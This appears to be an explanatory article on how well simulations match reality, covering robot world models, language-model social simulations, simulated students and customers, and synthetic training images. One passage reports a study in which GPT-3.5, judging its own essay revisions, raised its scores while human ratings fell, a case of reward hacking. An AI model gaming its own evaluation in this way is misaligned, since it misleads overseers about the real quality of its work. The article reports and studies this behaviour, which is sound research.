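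Shang and colleagues compared 14 models in WorldArena. They averaged 16 measures of video quality into a single score and correlated it with three other results:

| Compared with the combined video score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Human ratings | 0.825 |
| Success of policies trained on the generated examples | 0.600 |
| Success when the model plans the robot's actions | 0.360 |

The combined score predicts people's preferences much better than it predicts how well a model works as a source of training data or as a planner. But Shang and colleagues tested only six models in those two roles, on two tasks each, so the lower two correlations are very uncertain. The results also varied widely between tasks. A policy trained on videos from a model called RoboMaster succeeded 7 percent of the time at adjusting a bottle and 68 percent of the time at clicking a bell. With real training data, the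 rates were 77 and 66 percent.

The individual measures also rank the models differently. The vision-language model that Shang and colleagues used as a judge gave Veo 3.1, a commercial generator from Google, the highest score for realistic interaction between robot and objects, 0.79 out of 1, but Veo scored only 0.12 for how closely the robot arm followed the recorded path. Ctrl-World scored lower for interaction, at 0.62, but had the best score for the path, at 0.48. The comparison favours Ctrl-World because it received the robot's actions as input, while Veo had only a picture and a written instruction. A different path can also be a good way to do the task.

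Some of the measures can improve without the video getting better. *ProWorld* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluating videos at a lower frame rate could substantially raise WorldArena's motion scores. The paper omits those scores and the combined score from its own results, to avoid choosing a frame rate just because it gave better numbers.

### Why weak policies look better than they are

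Errors in a policy's favor do the most harm when the world model is used to test policies. The policy receives a generated view and chooses an action, the world model generates the next view, and this repeats until the attempt ends. The developer then counts how often the policy succeeded. If the gripper closes just beside a banana but the world model shows the banana rising with it, the attempt counts as a success. Each frame may look realistic, and someone watching the video cannot tell that the real banana would have stayed on the table.

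Shang and colleagues found that both world models they tested in this role gave policies consistently higher success rates than a conventional simulator did. They suspect that the models had partly overfitted to successful attempts. Robot training data consists largely of successful demonstrations, so it includes few examples of what happens after a missed grasp. Errors of this kind inflate the success rates of weak policies most, because those policies miss more often.

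Wang, Yan and colleagues tried to fix this with ProWorld in October 2026. They replayed recordings of successful attempts in a conventional simulator with the arm shifted slightly to one side, so that the gripper missed. The simulator's physics determined what happened to the object, and the researchers kept the attempts in which the object hardly left its starting height. These failures made up 10 percent of the data in the last round of training for the robot they wanted to test. ProWorld predicts the robot's joint positions as well as the camera views, since real policies use both.

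The researchers then compared ProWorld's estimates with success rates on a real robot, for three policies on four tasks. They fitted a straight line to the 12 results, once for a version trained without the simulated failures and once for a version trained with them:

- without failure data: estimated success = 0.76 × real success + 18.41
- with failure data: estimated success = 0.82 × real success + 10.53

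Putting some real success rates into the two lines gives these estimates:

| Real success | Estimate without failure data | Estimate with failure data |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 11% |
| 25% | 37% | 31% |
| 50% | 56% | 52% |
| 75% | 75% | 72% |
| 100% | 94% | 93% |

A policy that never succeeds on the real robot would appear to succeed almost one time in five without the failure data, and about one time in nine with it. The strongest policies score slightly too low in both versions. The failure data removed a good part of the overestimate for the weakest policies, but a developer could still mistake a useless policy for one that occasionally works.

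ProWorld's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the real success rates, against 0.33 for Ctrl-World and 0.67 for Cosmos 3 Nano. The correlation was already 0.93 without the simulated failures, so most of this lead has other causes. Correlation is also the wrong measure for detecting inflated success rates, because it would be a perfect 1 even if a world model added 20 percentage points to every policy's rate. That error wouldn't matter to a developer who only wants to know which of two policies is better, but it could mislead one who has to decide whether a policy is good enough to use.

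The result shows that overestimation can be reduced, at least under favourable conditions. Wang, Yan and colleagues had adapted ProWorld to the robot and tasks used in the test, and 12 results are too few to say how well it would do elsewhere. They also used a vision-language model to decide which generated attempts had succeeded. Some of the remaining overestimation may have arisen because this model counted failed attempts as successes, even where the video showed the failure correctly.

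## Simulated societies of language-model agents

Researchers also use language models to predict what people will do. In a *generative social simulation*, each simulated person, or agent, is a language model instructed to act and talk as a particular person would. Researchers study how many agents behave as a group, for example to see how a rumour spreads or how opinions polarise. Social scientists have run similar simulations since the 1970s, but the earlier agents followed a few fixed rules, which many critics found too crude. Language-model agents can converse, remember and give reasons, so they look far more like people. It is harder to check whether they behave like people, because researchers can't run a real society twice from the same starting point, the way they could with the tennis ball in Physics-IQ.

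### A believable village

Much of this work follows from Smallville, a village of 25 agents that *Generative Agents* (2023) describes. Each agent started with a *persona*, a paragraph about its character's job, family and habits. John Lin, for example, keeps a pharmacy, loves to help people and likes the couple next door. The language model was an early version of ChatGPT, and most of the work went into the software that decided what text to give it:

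1. The software stores everything an agent does or observes as a sentence in its *memory stream*.
2. When the agent has to act, the software scores each memory for how recently the agent used it, how important it is and how relevant it is to the situation. It adds the three scores and shows the model the memories with the highest totals.
3. Two or three times a day, the model draws general conclusions from recent memories, and the software stores these "reflections" as well.
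4. The model writes a plan for the day, breaks it into steps of 5 to 15 minutes, and changes it if something happens.
5. When two agents meet, the model writes each character's lines in turn, and both agents remember the conversation.

Without a plan, the model would have one character eat lunch at noon, at 12:30 and again at 1 p.m., because eating lunch is believable at each of those times.

After two simulated days, the researchers interviewed the agents about themselves, their memories and their plans. They recruited 100 people online to watch a replay of one agent's life and rank five sets of answers by how believable they were. One set came from the full system and three from versions with parts of the memory switched off. The fifth came from a paid worker who had watched the same replay and answered in character. The full system scored highest, at 29.9. The human role-players scored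 23.0, ahead of only the version with no memory at all, which scored 21.2.

The evaluators could look up an agent's memories and catch answers that contradicted them, but otherwise they were testing only face validity. There is no real John Lin to compare the answers with, and the role-players were also guessing what he would say. The lack of a real person to compare with matters little for a game character, but more for testing social theories, another use that *Generative Agents* proposes.

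Researchers gave one agent, Isabella, the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. Twelve others heard about it, and five came. Of the seven who stayed away, three said they were busy, and four said they were interested but never planned to go. Their behavior is lifelike, but nobody knows how many people in a real village would have come.

### How researchers check these simulations

Larooij and Törnberg's published review, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2025), examined 35 studies in which language-model agents interact. Fifteen relied on subjective judgement alone, and 22 used it as their main form of validation. In some studies the judge was itself a language model, in the worst cases rating its own output. The review also counts most comparisons with well-known social patterns as subjective, because the researchers decide whether, say, a cluster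 of like-minded agents resembles an echo chamber. One person classified all the studies, so some borderline cases could have been classified differently.

About half of the studies included some objective comparison with outside evidence, which is more than older simulations usually did. Larooij and Törnberg argue that even these studies rarely establish operational validity, often because they test the wrong thing. If a simulation is meant to show how a feed algorithm changes behaviour on social media, researchers should compare what its simulated users share and whom they follow with real users' behaviour, rather than check whether the posts are realistic in style.

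Language models' training data includes social science research. If a simulated network ends up with a few very popular members, as real networks do, the pattern may come from published findings in that data rather than from the agents' interactions.

Most of the studies also drew their conclusions from a single run, although the same simulation can turn out differently each time. Cost is one reason. Larooij and Törnberg estimated that, at June 2025 prices, one run with 100 agents cost $5 with a very cheap model and $100 with GPT-4.1. Testing ten values each of two settings, with ten runs per combination, takes 1,000 runs, which would cost $5,000 with the cheap model and $100,000 with GPT-4.1. (The review gives the second figure as half a million, which doesn't follow from its own prices.) More prominent studies may do better. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and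 colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies from leading conferences or with many citations, and found that 20 had varied at least one part of the set-up to see whether the results held.

### Sounding human and meaning the same thing

One response to the weakness of human judges is to use a program instead. For *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues collected real replies from X, Bluesky and a politics forum on Reddit, then had language models imitate particular users by writing one-sentence replies to the same kinds of post. They tested nine open-weight models, which anyone can download. Eight had 4 to 8 billion parameters, and one had 70 billion.

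A *classifier*, a program that learns from examples to sort texts into categories, then tried to tell the generated replies from human ones. It saw equal numbers of each, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Pagan and colleagues compared five set-ups, each adding something to the one before:

1. a plain request for a reply
2. a persona, which GPT-4o wrote from the user's past replies
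3. ten of the user's real replies, as examples of style
4. relevant earlier posts by the same user
5. *fine-tuning*, which means training the model further, here on real replies

When models were given only a persona, which Pagan and colleagues treat as the standard method, the classifier was right at least 85 percent of the time for every model on every platform. The persona made almost no difference. Examples of the user's style lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and earlier posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. Fine-tuning made some models harder to detect and others easier. After all the optimisation, including the selection step below, the classifier was still right 70 to 80 percent of the time.

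Those figures are for single replies, and a simulated user writes many. If a classifier is right 75 percent of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote over five replies from one account will be right about 90 percent of the time.

In the selection step, each model wrote 20 candidate replies to a post, and Pagan and colleagues kept either the most human-sounding one or the one closest in meaning to the user's real reply. To find the most human-sounding reply, they used a second classifier, which looked at features such as word length, hashtags and sentiment, and kept the candidate it rated most likely to be human-written. To find the reply closest in meaning, they used *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They kept the candidate whose embedding was most similar to that of the real reply.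 A similarity score of 1 is a perfect match, and unrelated texts score near 0.

| Median similarity to the real reply | Bluesky | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona only, no selection | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Most human-sounding of 20 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Closest in meaning of 20 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

Selecting the most human-sounding candidate reply typically lowered the main classifier's accuracy by 5 to 10 points compared with the best set-up without selection. But the selected replies scored 0.15 to 0.19 lower on similarity in meaning to the actual reply than the closest candidates did. Selecting the candidate closest in meaning raised similarity by 42 to 68 percent over the persona set-up, but often made the replies little or no harder to detect. This method also can't be used in a real simulation, because it requires the reply that the simulation is supposed to predict.

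Pagan and colleagues conclude that sounding human and meaning the same thing are competing goals, but their figures suggest that the two are nearly unrelated, so selecting for one gets you almost none of the other. The two methods picked the same candidate 5 to 10 percent of the time. Chance alone would give 5 percent, and if the goals conflicted, the overlap should be lower than that. The earlier steps provide better evidence of a conflict, because the set-ups that were hardest to detect also drifted away from the real replies. On Reddit, the median similarity fell from 0.25 to 0.20.

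The tuning seems to have removed some differences between generated and human replies and hidden others. Before tuning, the generated replies on X differed from human ones in some 15 to 20 categories of topic and emotion across the models. Afterwards, the replies from three of the nine models differed in only seven. But as hashtags and emojis became less useful for identifying generated replies, average word length became the most useful clue. Differences in emotional tone and toxicity also persisted.

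These results come mostly from small models, and the claim that larger ones do no better is based on one model from 2024. Current frontier models might do better or worse. The models also had to write a single sentence, which may have given the classifier an extra clue if the human messages were longer. Embeddings are a rough measure of meaning, and two real people replying to the same post would often say different things. Without knowing how similar human replies would be to each other, it's hard to say how bad a score of 0.2 is.

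### How believable people add up to the wrong group

Even if every agent passed as human, the group could still behave unlike a human one, mainly because language models tend to play what Wu and colleagues call an "average persona". Training rewards a model for predicting likely text, so it favours common views and ways of speaking over rare ones. Each answer is then fairly typical of people, but the answers vary less than people's do.

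In one experiment that Wu and colleagues describe, players choose a number and try to come closest to two-thirds of the average choice. GPT-4 reproduced the most popular human choices, 33, 50 and 66, but chose other numbers much less often than people did.

A simulation can have believable agents who match real people on average and still get the group's behavior wrong, as an invented example in the style of the sociologist Mark Granovetter's work on thresholds shows. A hundred people are deciding whether to join a protest. One will go alone, another will go once one person has joined, another once two have, and so on up to someone who waits for 99. Each person who joins brings the next, until all 100 have joined. On average, they wait for 49.5 others. If 100 agents who each wait for 50 others replace them, every agent is believable and the average is almost exactly right, but the protest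 never happens because nobody goes first.

Some questions don't depend on this kind of variety. The economist Thomas Schelling showed in 1971 that neighbourhoods can become segregated even if everyone has the same mild preference about their neighbours, and language-model agents have reproduced the result. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend checking variety most carefully where the outcome depends on it, as with tipping points. Of the 21 studies in their review, 14 compared the simulation with some evidence about people. All 14 checked the average, but only nine checked the spread, and seven of those nine found less variety than among people.

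Training chatbots to be helpful may add to the problem. In Smallville, other agents suggested that Isabella's party include a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event. Isabella rarely said no, and over time the suggestions changed the agent's stated interests. This is believable behavior for one host, but a simulated village where almost everyone is so agreeable will probably be worse at simulating conflict.

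Group behavior also depends on things outside the conversation. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, point out that the same population can behave very differently under different voting rules, moderation policies or recommendation algorithms. A simulation that consists only of agents exchanging messages can't properly test a policy that works by changing who sees which posts, however realistic the dialogue is.

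### Agents compared with the people they imitate

Some researchers have simulated real people and compared the agents' answers with those people's own, which was not possible with Smallville. These studies mostly test agents one at a time, so we learn from them about the members of a simulated society but not about how they interact.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments, then repeated these tests two weeks later. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 to imitate each person. The researchers withheld the answers it had to predict and removed questions that overlapped too much with the interview. These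 are the results on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes:

| Source of the predicted answers | Agreement with the person |
|---|---|
| Always the most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model with demographic details | 60.4% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

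With only details such as age, race and political party, the model did barely better than giving everyone the same answers. Its answers also matched those of a generic agent with no information about the person (75 percent) more often than the person's own (61 percent), as one would expect from an average persona. Using the interview and survey together closed two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of always giving the most common answer and the consistency of people's own answers. I'd call that a real success for simulation, but it took much more information about each person than a believable character sketch contains.

 

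The group statistics also improved, but less completely. The spread of answers was 70 percent of the real spread with demographics alone and 87 percent with the interview and survey. The protest example is deliberately sensitive, and a spread 13 percent too narrow would still stop the protest, because the boldest agent would wait for more than six others. The simulations also exaggerated the effects in the five experiments, by a median factor of 8.2 with demographics and 4.9 with the fuller information. In the economic games, the extra information didn't help, and no version of the prompted model clearly beat predicting the average choice. Park and colleagues caution that accuracy for individuals does not guarantee an accurate population.

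Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got weaker results from a harder test. They ran 19 new studies on both people and their *digital twins*, agents each built from one person's answers to more than 500 questions. Accuracy, measured by how close each simulated answer was to the person's own on the response scale, was 0.748 for the twins, 0.746 for agents given only demographic details, and 0.629 for random answers. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged only 0.20, compared with 0.145 for the demographic agents. The new studies covered subjects further from the information the twins had, and the models were older, so the two sets of results don't necessarily conflict.

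Simulations can do better at predicting how a whole population will answer. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports an average error of 0.045 on survey questions held out of training, meaning that about 4.5 percent of the simulated answers would have to change to match the real distribution. A statistical model based on demographics had an error of 0.051, and using the national figure gave 0.056. The held-out questions came from the same families of surveys as the training data, so they were fairly similar to what the system had been trained on.

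### Correcting simulated answers with real ones

Another approach is to assume that the simulated answers will be wrong and measure by how much. In *Validating language models as study participants*, Jessica Hullman contrasts this with the usual practice of showing that a model reproduces a few human results and then trusting it on related questions. Even a small error can mislead if it differs between groups. If a model overstates young people's support for a policy by 5 points and understates old people's by 5, the overall average may be right while the difference between the groups is off by 10 points.

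The correction combines a small human sample with a large simulated one. Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of a population supports a policy:

1. The researcher asks 200 randomly chosen people, and 52 percent say yes.
2. The model predicts the answers of the same 200 people, and 60 percent of its predictions are yes. It is therefore 8 points too high.
3. The model predicts the answers of 10,000 more people from the same population, and 61 percent are yes.
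4. The researcher subtracts the 8 points from 61 and gets 53 percent.

The same calculation can start from the human result of 52 percent and add the 1-point difference between the large and small simulated samples. In practice, researchers multiply that difference by a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on how well the model's predictions track real answers. If the model is useless, the weight should be close to 0, which leaves an estimate close to the human result. The model can therefore be badly biased without biasing the estimate, provided that the 200 people represent the population.

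But the gain is modest. With a very large simulated sample and the best weight, the correction makes a human sample as precise as one 1/(1 − r²) times its size, where r is the correlation between real and simulated answers. At the average correlation that Peng and colleagues found, 0.20, 200 people with the correction would give about the same precision as 208 without it. Hullman reports gains of at most about 15 percent in the few demonstrations so far, which would correspond to a correlation of about 0.36. Human answers are noisy, so even a very good model may not add much.

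The researcher also needs new human answers for each new question, since the model's error on one question may differ from its error on another. This is manageable for a survey, but in a simulated society the equivalent of one respondent is a whole group, so the researcher would need to observe many real villages or social networks to estimate how much the simulated ones differ from them.

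## Simulated students and simulated users

Developers also use language models to simulate one person, such as a student whose mistakes a tutoring program has to diagnose or a customer who tries out a company's service agent. These simulations are easier to check than simulations of whole societies because researchers can compare them with real people doing the same task.

### Mistakes that look like a student's

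Teachers would like to know which mistakes students will make on a new programming exercise, but real examples accumulate only after classes have used it. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could supply the mistakes in advance. They used 37 exercises from an introductory Java course at Virginia Tech and 74,080 different programs that students submitted in 2019. All were valid Java but did the wrong thing.

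Five models from 2024 and 2025 then wrote faulty programs for the same exercises. The prompts asked for several plausible student attempts at each one, with exactly one significant logical error per program. The researchers compared a direct request, a prompt that had the model describe the mistake before making it, and a loop from *Self-Refine* (2023), which improves a model's output without any further training:

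1. The model writes a set of faulty programs.
2. A second instance of the model, the critic, checks them against a rubric and explains which ones need changes.
3. A third instance, the refiner, rewrites those programs.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the critic accepts the whole set, for up to four rounds.

The judge in this loop is a language model, and it may miss the same flaws the writer misses. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 revised 23 college application essays over five rounds, acting as both author and judge. The judge's scores climbed well above those of human readers, whose scores fell in the last round. A copy of the model that had not seen the earlier drafts and feedback gave scores close to the human ones. The problem was milder with GPT-4, and both models are now old, but the experiment shows that a judge's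 scores can rise while the work gets no better.

To have people judge the Java programs, Keramati and colleagues took six real and six synthetic programs for each exercise. The synthetic ones came from Claude Sonnet 4 with Self-Refine, their best-performing combination. Two of the researchers practised on 43 programs and agreed on definitions, then divided the other 401 between them. Without knowing the source, they decided whether a student or a model had written each program, rated how authentic the mistake seemed from 1 to 5, and assigned the main error to one of eight categories.

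The annotators mistook 164 of the 196 synthetic programs, or 83.7 percent, for students' work. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because an annotator who always answered "student" would have reached 100 percent, and the paper doesn't report how often the annotators recognised the 205 real programs. But even if they recognised all of them, they classified only 59 percent of all the programs correctly, compared with about half by guessing. The synthetic programs also received a higher average rating for authenticity than the real ones, 4.27 against 3.78.

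The two sets of errors were quite different, however:

| Main error | Real students | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty condition in an "if" or "while" statement | 24.9% | 46.4% |
| Boundary error, such as counting one too far | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Misunderstanding of the problem or the intended method | 14.6% | 16.8% |
| Wrong use of a built-in method | 9.3% | 5.6% |
| Loop that never ends | 1.5% | 0.5% |
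| Variable scope, such as creating a variable in the wrong place | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| Mix-up over data types | 3.9% | 0.5% |
| Other | 28.3% | 7.1% |

(The synthetic column adds up to 98.8 percent, so two programs seem to be missing from it.)

About a third of the synthetic programs would have to move to another category for the columns to match. Faulty conditions and boundary errors account for 68 percent of the synthetic programs but only 37 percent of the real ones. The "other" category, which includes programs with several faults at once, an awkward structure or a wrong overall strategy, is four times as common among real students. A tutoring program trained only on the synthetic set would have no examples of scope errors.

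The higher authenticity rating comes partly from the scale. Annotators rated whether the error reflected a genuine beginner's misconception, so a program with one clear misconception tended to score higher than one with several tangled faults. The prompt had also asked the model for exactly one error, so the model was writing to much the same standard the annotators applied. Real students had no such instructions, and their programs could score lower for being messy, as students' programs often are.

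Keramati and colleagues describe the model as "an idealized novice", which is similar to the average persona in simulated societies. Such a novice may be fine for an exercise in which learners practise spotting one misconception at a time, but it is a poor basis for predicting what a whole class will get wrong.

Different instructions might produce a more realistic mixture. Keramati and colleagues cite an earlier study, *Synthetic Students* (2024), in which GPT-4 produced an implausible distribution of bugs by default and a realistic one when the prompt listed common errors and their typical frequencies. But for a new exercise, those frequencies are part of what the teacher is trying to find out.

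### What refinement changed

Keramati and colleagues also measured the distance between programs automatically, by representing each program as a tree of its parts and counting the changes needed to turn one tree into another. They measured variety as the average distance between programs that a model wrote for the same exercise. To measure resemblance to real work, they used the distance from each synthetic program to the most similar student submission they could find, so lower numbers mean a closer match.

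| Model | Variety, direct request | Variety, Self-Refine | Distance to real work, direct request | Distance to real work, Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.3 | 46.9 | 22.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 25.3 | 26.0 | 34.3 | 49.9 |
| GPT-5 | 52.5 | 60.0 | 93.8 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.0 | 59.3 | 56.7 | 82.0 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4 | 44.4 | 39.7 | 16.2 |

With Claude Sonnet 4, refinement brought the programs closer to real submissions than either other method did, but it also made them less varied. Grok Code Fast 1's programs improved even more and kept their variety, so this trade-off is avoidable. With GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same refinement loop made the programs less like real students' work.

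The distance measure requires only one close match for each synthetic program, so a model could score well by repeating a single common mistake. The paper also doesn't compare the models' variety with that of real submissions, so we can't tell whether 46.9 is too low. The synthetic programs generally resembled students' programs less on the exercises with the most student submissions, which the researchers treat as the ones where students struggled most.

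The human ratings are also limited evidence. Only two people made them, both of whom helped write the study. After the practice round only one of them rated each program, so we don't know how often they would have agreed. Other teachers might also have used the "other" category differently.

### Simulated customers

Developers who test an agent often have another language model play its user, because hiring people to try out every new version would be slow and expensive. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, the simulated customer receives a goal, such as returning an air purifier, and the agent can look up and change records in a shop's or airline's database. At the end, a program checks whether the database is in the correct state.

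In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people recruited to play the customer in τ-bench's 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models as customers, and with the most favourable ones it succeeded 77.8 percent of the time, 14 percentage points more than with people.

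Simulated customers were generally more cooperative than people. GPT-4o used polite words in 49 percent of its messages, compared with 15 percent for people. Messages of three words or fewer made up 1 percent of GPT-4o's messages and 29 percent of people's. Simulators also tended to give more details at the start and complain less. In one task, a person who typed fragments such as a name and postcode needed eight turns, while GPT-4o finished in three.

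People are an imperfect standard here because they were also playing assigned roles. The automatic check is also imperfect. Of the conversations it marked as failures, the human customers considered 71 percent successful.

Simulated users don't always make an agent look better. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. They defined difficulty by how often the agent, GPT-4o, had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer, from never to always. This selection fixed the average success rate with simulated customers at 50 percent. The rate with participants in the United States was 45.2 percent, which looks fairly close.

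But larger errors were cancelling out. On tasks the agent had never completed with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8 percent of the time with people. On those it had completed 60 percent of the time, it succeeded only 39.0 percent of the time with people. Part of the first gap is probably chance, since tasks chosen because the agent failed them five times out of five will tend to go better on another attempt, whoever plays the customer. This selection effect doesn't explain the drop from 60 to 39 percent, although three tasks are too few to measure that drop well.

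The average also hid differences between groups of people. The agent succeeded 50.6 percent of the time with speakers of Standard American English, almost exactly the simulated average, but 39.4 percent of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated customer also raised the same agent's success rate from 67.0 to 75.9 percent on the full set of 115 retail tasks.

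Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human customers. They blamed the agent alone for 49 percent of the failures with simulated customers and 24 percent of those with people. The human customers more often caused the failure themselves, for instance by misunderstanding the task or following only part of it. A developer who relies on simulated customers will see too few of these failures and may not design the agent to handle them.

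### Making simulated customers more realistic

Prompting a simulator to behave more like a person can make its results less accurate. Zhou, Sun and colleagues used their own findings to write a prompt that told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and push back. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 percent, closer to the 11 percent for people on those tasks. But expressions of uncertainty, which had been about right at 7 percent, rose to 13 percent. The average gap between simulated and human success rates, measured across groups of tasks of similar difficulty, grew from 18 to 29 percentage points.

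Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, found a similar conflict on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The agent succeeded 61 percent of the time with people. The table shows how far its success rate with simulated customers was from that figure, in percentage points:

| How the simulator gets its persona | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT 5.4 Mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
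| No persona | 21 | 9 | 21 |
| PPol | 45 | 22 | 34 |
| RealUserSim | 43 | 11 | 32 |
| CUE | 35 | 9 | 12 |

PPol automatically revises its persona-writing programs to make the simulated users more realistic and varied. It beat the other two persona methods with all three models on a measure of natural behaviour that uses the same features as this tuning, but it also had the largest error in the success rate every time. CUE, which Kantharuban and Mueller developed, learns from differences between real users' messages and generic simulated replies. It did much better than using no persona with Gemini, no better with GPT and worse with Llama. Realism and accurate success rates can therefore improve together, but developers have to measure both.

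### Customers who lose interest

Paid participants who play a customer usually pursue their assigned goal, whereas real customers can change their minds. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in a sample of these conversations, a simulator generated the customer's next message from the real exchange so far. Another language model then classified both the simulated message and the real one.

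The simulator matched eventual buyers closely but made eventual non-buyers seem too interested. Real non-buyers showed resistance in 25.1 percent of messages, compared with 13.5 percent for simulated ones. Real non-buyers were weighing up the purchase 21.9 percent of the time, compared with 40.1 percent for simulated ones. An agent tested on these simulated customers would get too little practice with people who are about to leave.

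Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient. The average error fell to about a fifth, but the difference between buyers and non-buyers hardly changed, because the simulator now made buyers too reluctant. Chen concludes that better prompting doesn't solve the problem. That may be too pessimistic, because the simulator didn't know how the conversation would end. Suppose that at some point half of the customers resist and later leave, while the other half keep deliberating and later buy. Even a perfect simulator that can't yet tell them apart will produce both reactions equally often for each group, so it will seem too keen compared with those who left and too reluctant compared with those who bought. The simulator does show too much interest overall, but correcting that would still leave some of the difference between buyers and non-buyers.

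### Testing the realism scores

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested the scores that researchers use to grade user simulators in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. They planted ten faults, one at a time, in simulated users working with agents on projects such as web apps and games. For example, they told some users to approve broken work, favour one agent or pursue the wrong goal. They counted a fault as detected if any score reliably fell. Of three existing sets of measures, two detected six faults and one detected five. A fourth set, adapted from an index by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, detected none.

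VISTA, one of the existing sets of measures, checks whether simulated users stay consistent with their descriptions. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues found that groups of users told to approve broken work almost always scored higher than groups of normal users, even on the best of VISTA's measures.

Their own set of measures detected all ten faults, though they designed it in response to gaps they had found in the other sets. It also had trouble with simulated users that stopped too early. The normal simulated users took more turns than real people, so stopping early made the conversation length more realistic and raised several of the scores for resemblance to real users.

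Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons between agents, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and both easy and hard cases. If the agents rank differently with people, the developer knows not to rely on the simulated ranking.

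## Synthetic training images chosen for realism

An image classifier, a program that names what a picture shows, learns from thousands of labelled examples. Real photographs can be scarce, private or expensive to label, so developers sometimes use an image generator to produce the training set. They often choose the generator, its settings and which images to keep by how real the images look. But a training set is correct for this purpose if a classifier trained on it works on real photographs.

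### Judging realism by eye and by program

In a visual Turing test, the image version of the Turing test for simulations, generated images count as realistic if people can't tell them from real ones. But people look at only a few images at a time, so they can easily miss that a set of 10,000 dog pictures has hardly any dogs seen from behind.

Researchers therefore often report the *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID), which compares a whole set of generated images with a whole set of real ones:

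1. Inception, a network that learned to classify photographs, converts every image into a list of numbers describing its features.
2. A program calculates the average list for the real images, μ_r, and for the generated ones, μ_g. It also calculates two covariance matrices, Σ_r and Σ_g, which record how much each feature varies and which features vary together.
3. The program combines them, where tr means the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries:

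FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_rΣ_g)^½)

Lower is better, and the distance is zero if the averages and covariances match. With a single feature, FID is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose the real images have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. A generator with an average of 6 and the right standard deviation makes images that are all slightly off, and it gets an FID of 1. A generator with the right average and a standard deviation of 1 gets the same score, but its images are too alike.

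An older measure, the Inception Score, is higher when a classifier is confident about what each image shows and when the set covers many categories. The score does not drop if every dog in the set looks the same.

### Training on generated images and testing on real ones

Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, used a more direct test. They replaced every training image in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with a generated image from the same category. They then trained a classifier on the generated images and called its accuracy on real photographs the *classification accuracy score*. By their count, other researchers had independently come up with the idea at least four times, but had mostly tried it on smaller generators.

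In the results below, top-1 accuracy counts only the classifier's first guess, and top-5 accuracy counts any of its best five.

| Training images | FID | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 2.5 | 73.1% | 91.5% |
| BigGAN-deep | 11.8 | 42.7% | 65.9% |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 38.1 | 54.8% | 77.6% |
| Real photographs, compressed and rebuilt by VQ-VAE-2 | 8.7 | 69.9% | 89.5% |

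BigGAN-deep was one of the best image generators of its time, and its images were nearly photorealistic. Training a classifier on them instead of real photographs cut its top-1 accuracy by 41.6 percent and its top-5 accuracy by 27.9 percent. (The paper's abstract swaps these two figures.) The classifier failed to recognise any real balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners or spatulas.

VQ-VAE-2 had a much worse FID but produced better training data. The last row conflicts with FID even more. The rebuilt photographs look almost identical to the originals, yet their FID of 8.7 is worse than the 7.4 that BigGAN-deep achieved at another setting. The classifier trained on the rebuilt photographs reached 69.9 percent, compared with 39.1 percent for the one trained on those BigGAN-deep images.

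The accuracy score has weaknesses too. A generator that had memorised the real training photographs would get full marks, so a low score is more informative than a high one.

### Cleaner images, less variety

BigGAN-deep makes each image from a list of random numbers. Its *truncation* setting limits how far these numbers can be from zero, and the software redraws any that fall outside the limit. A low limit gives cleaner but more similar images, so a developer who judges by eye would be tempted to choose one. Ravuri and Vinyals tried eight settings, including these:

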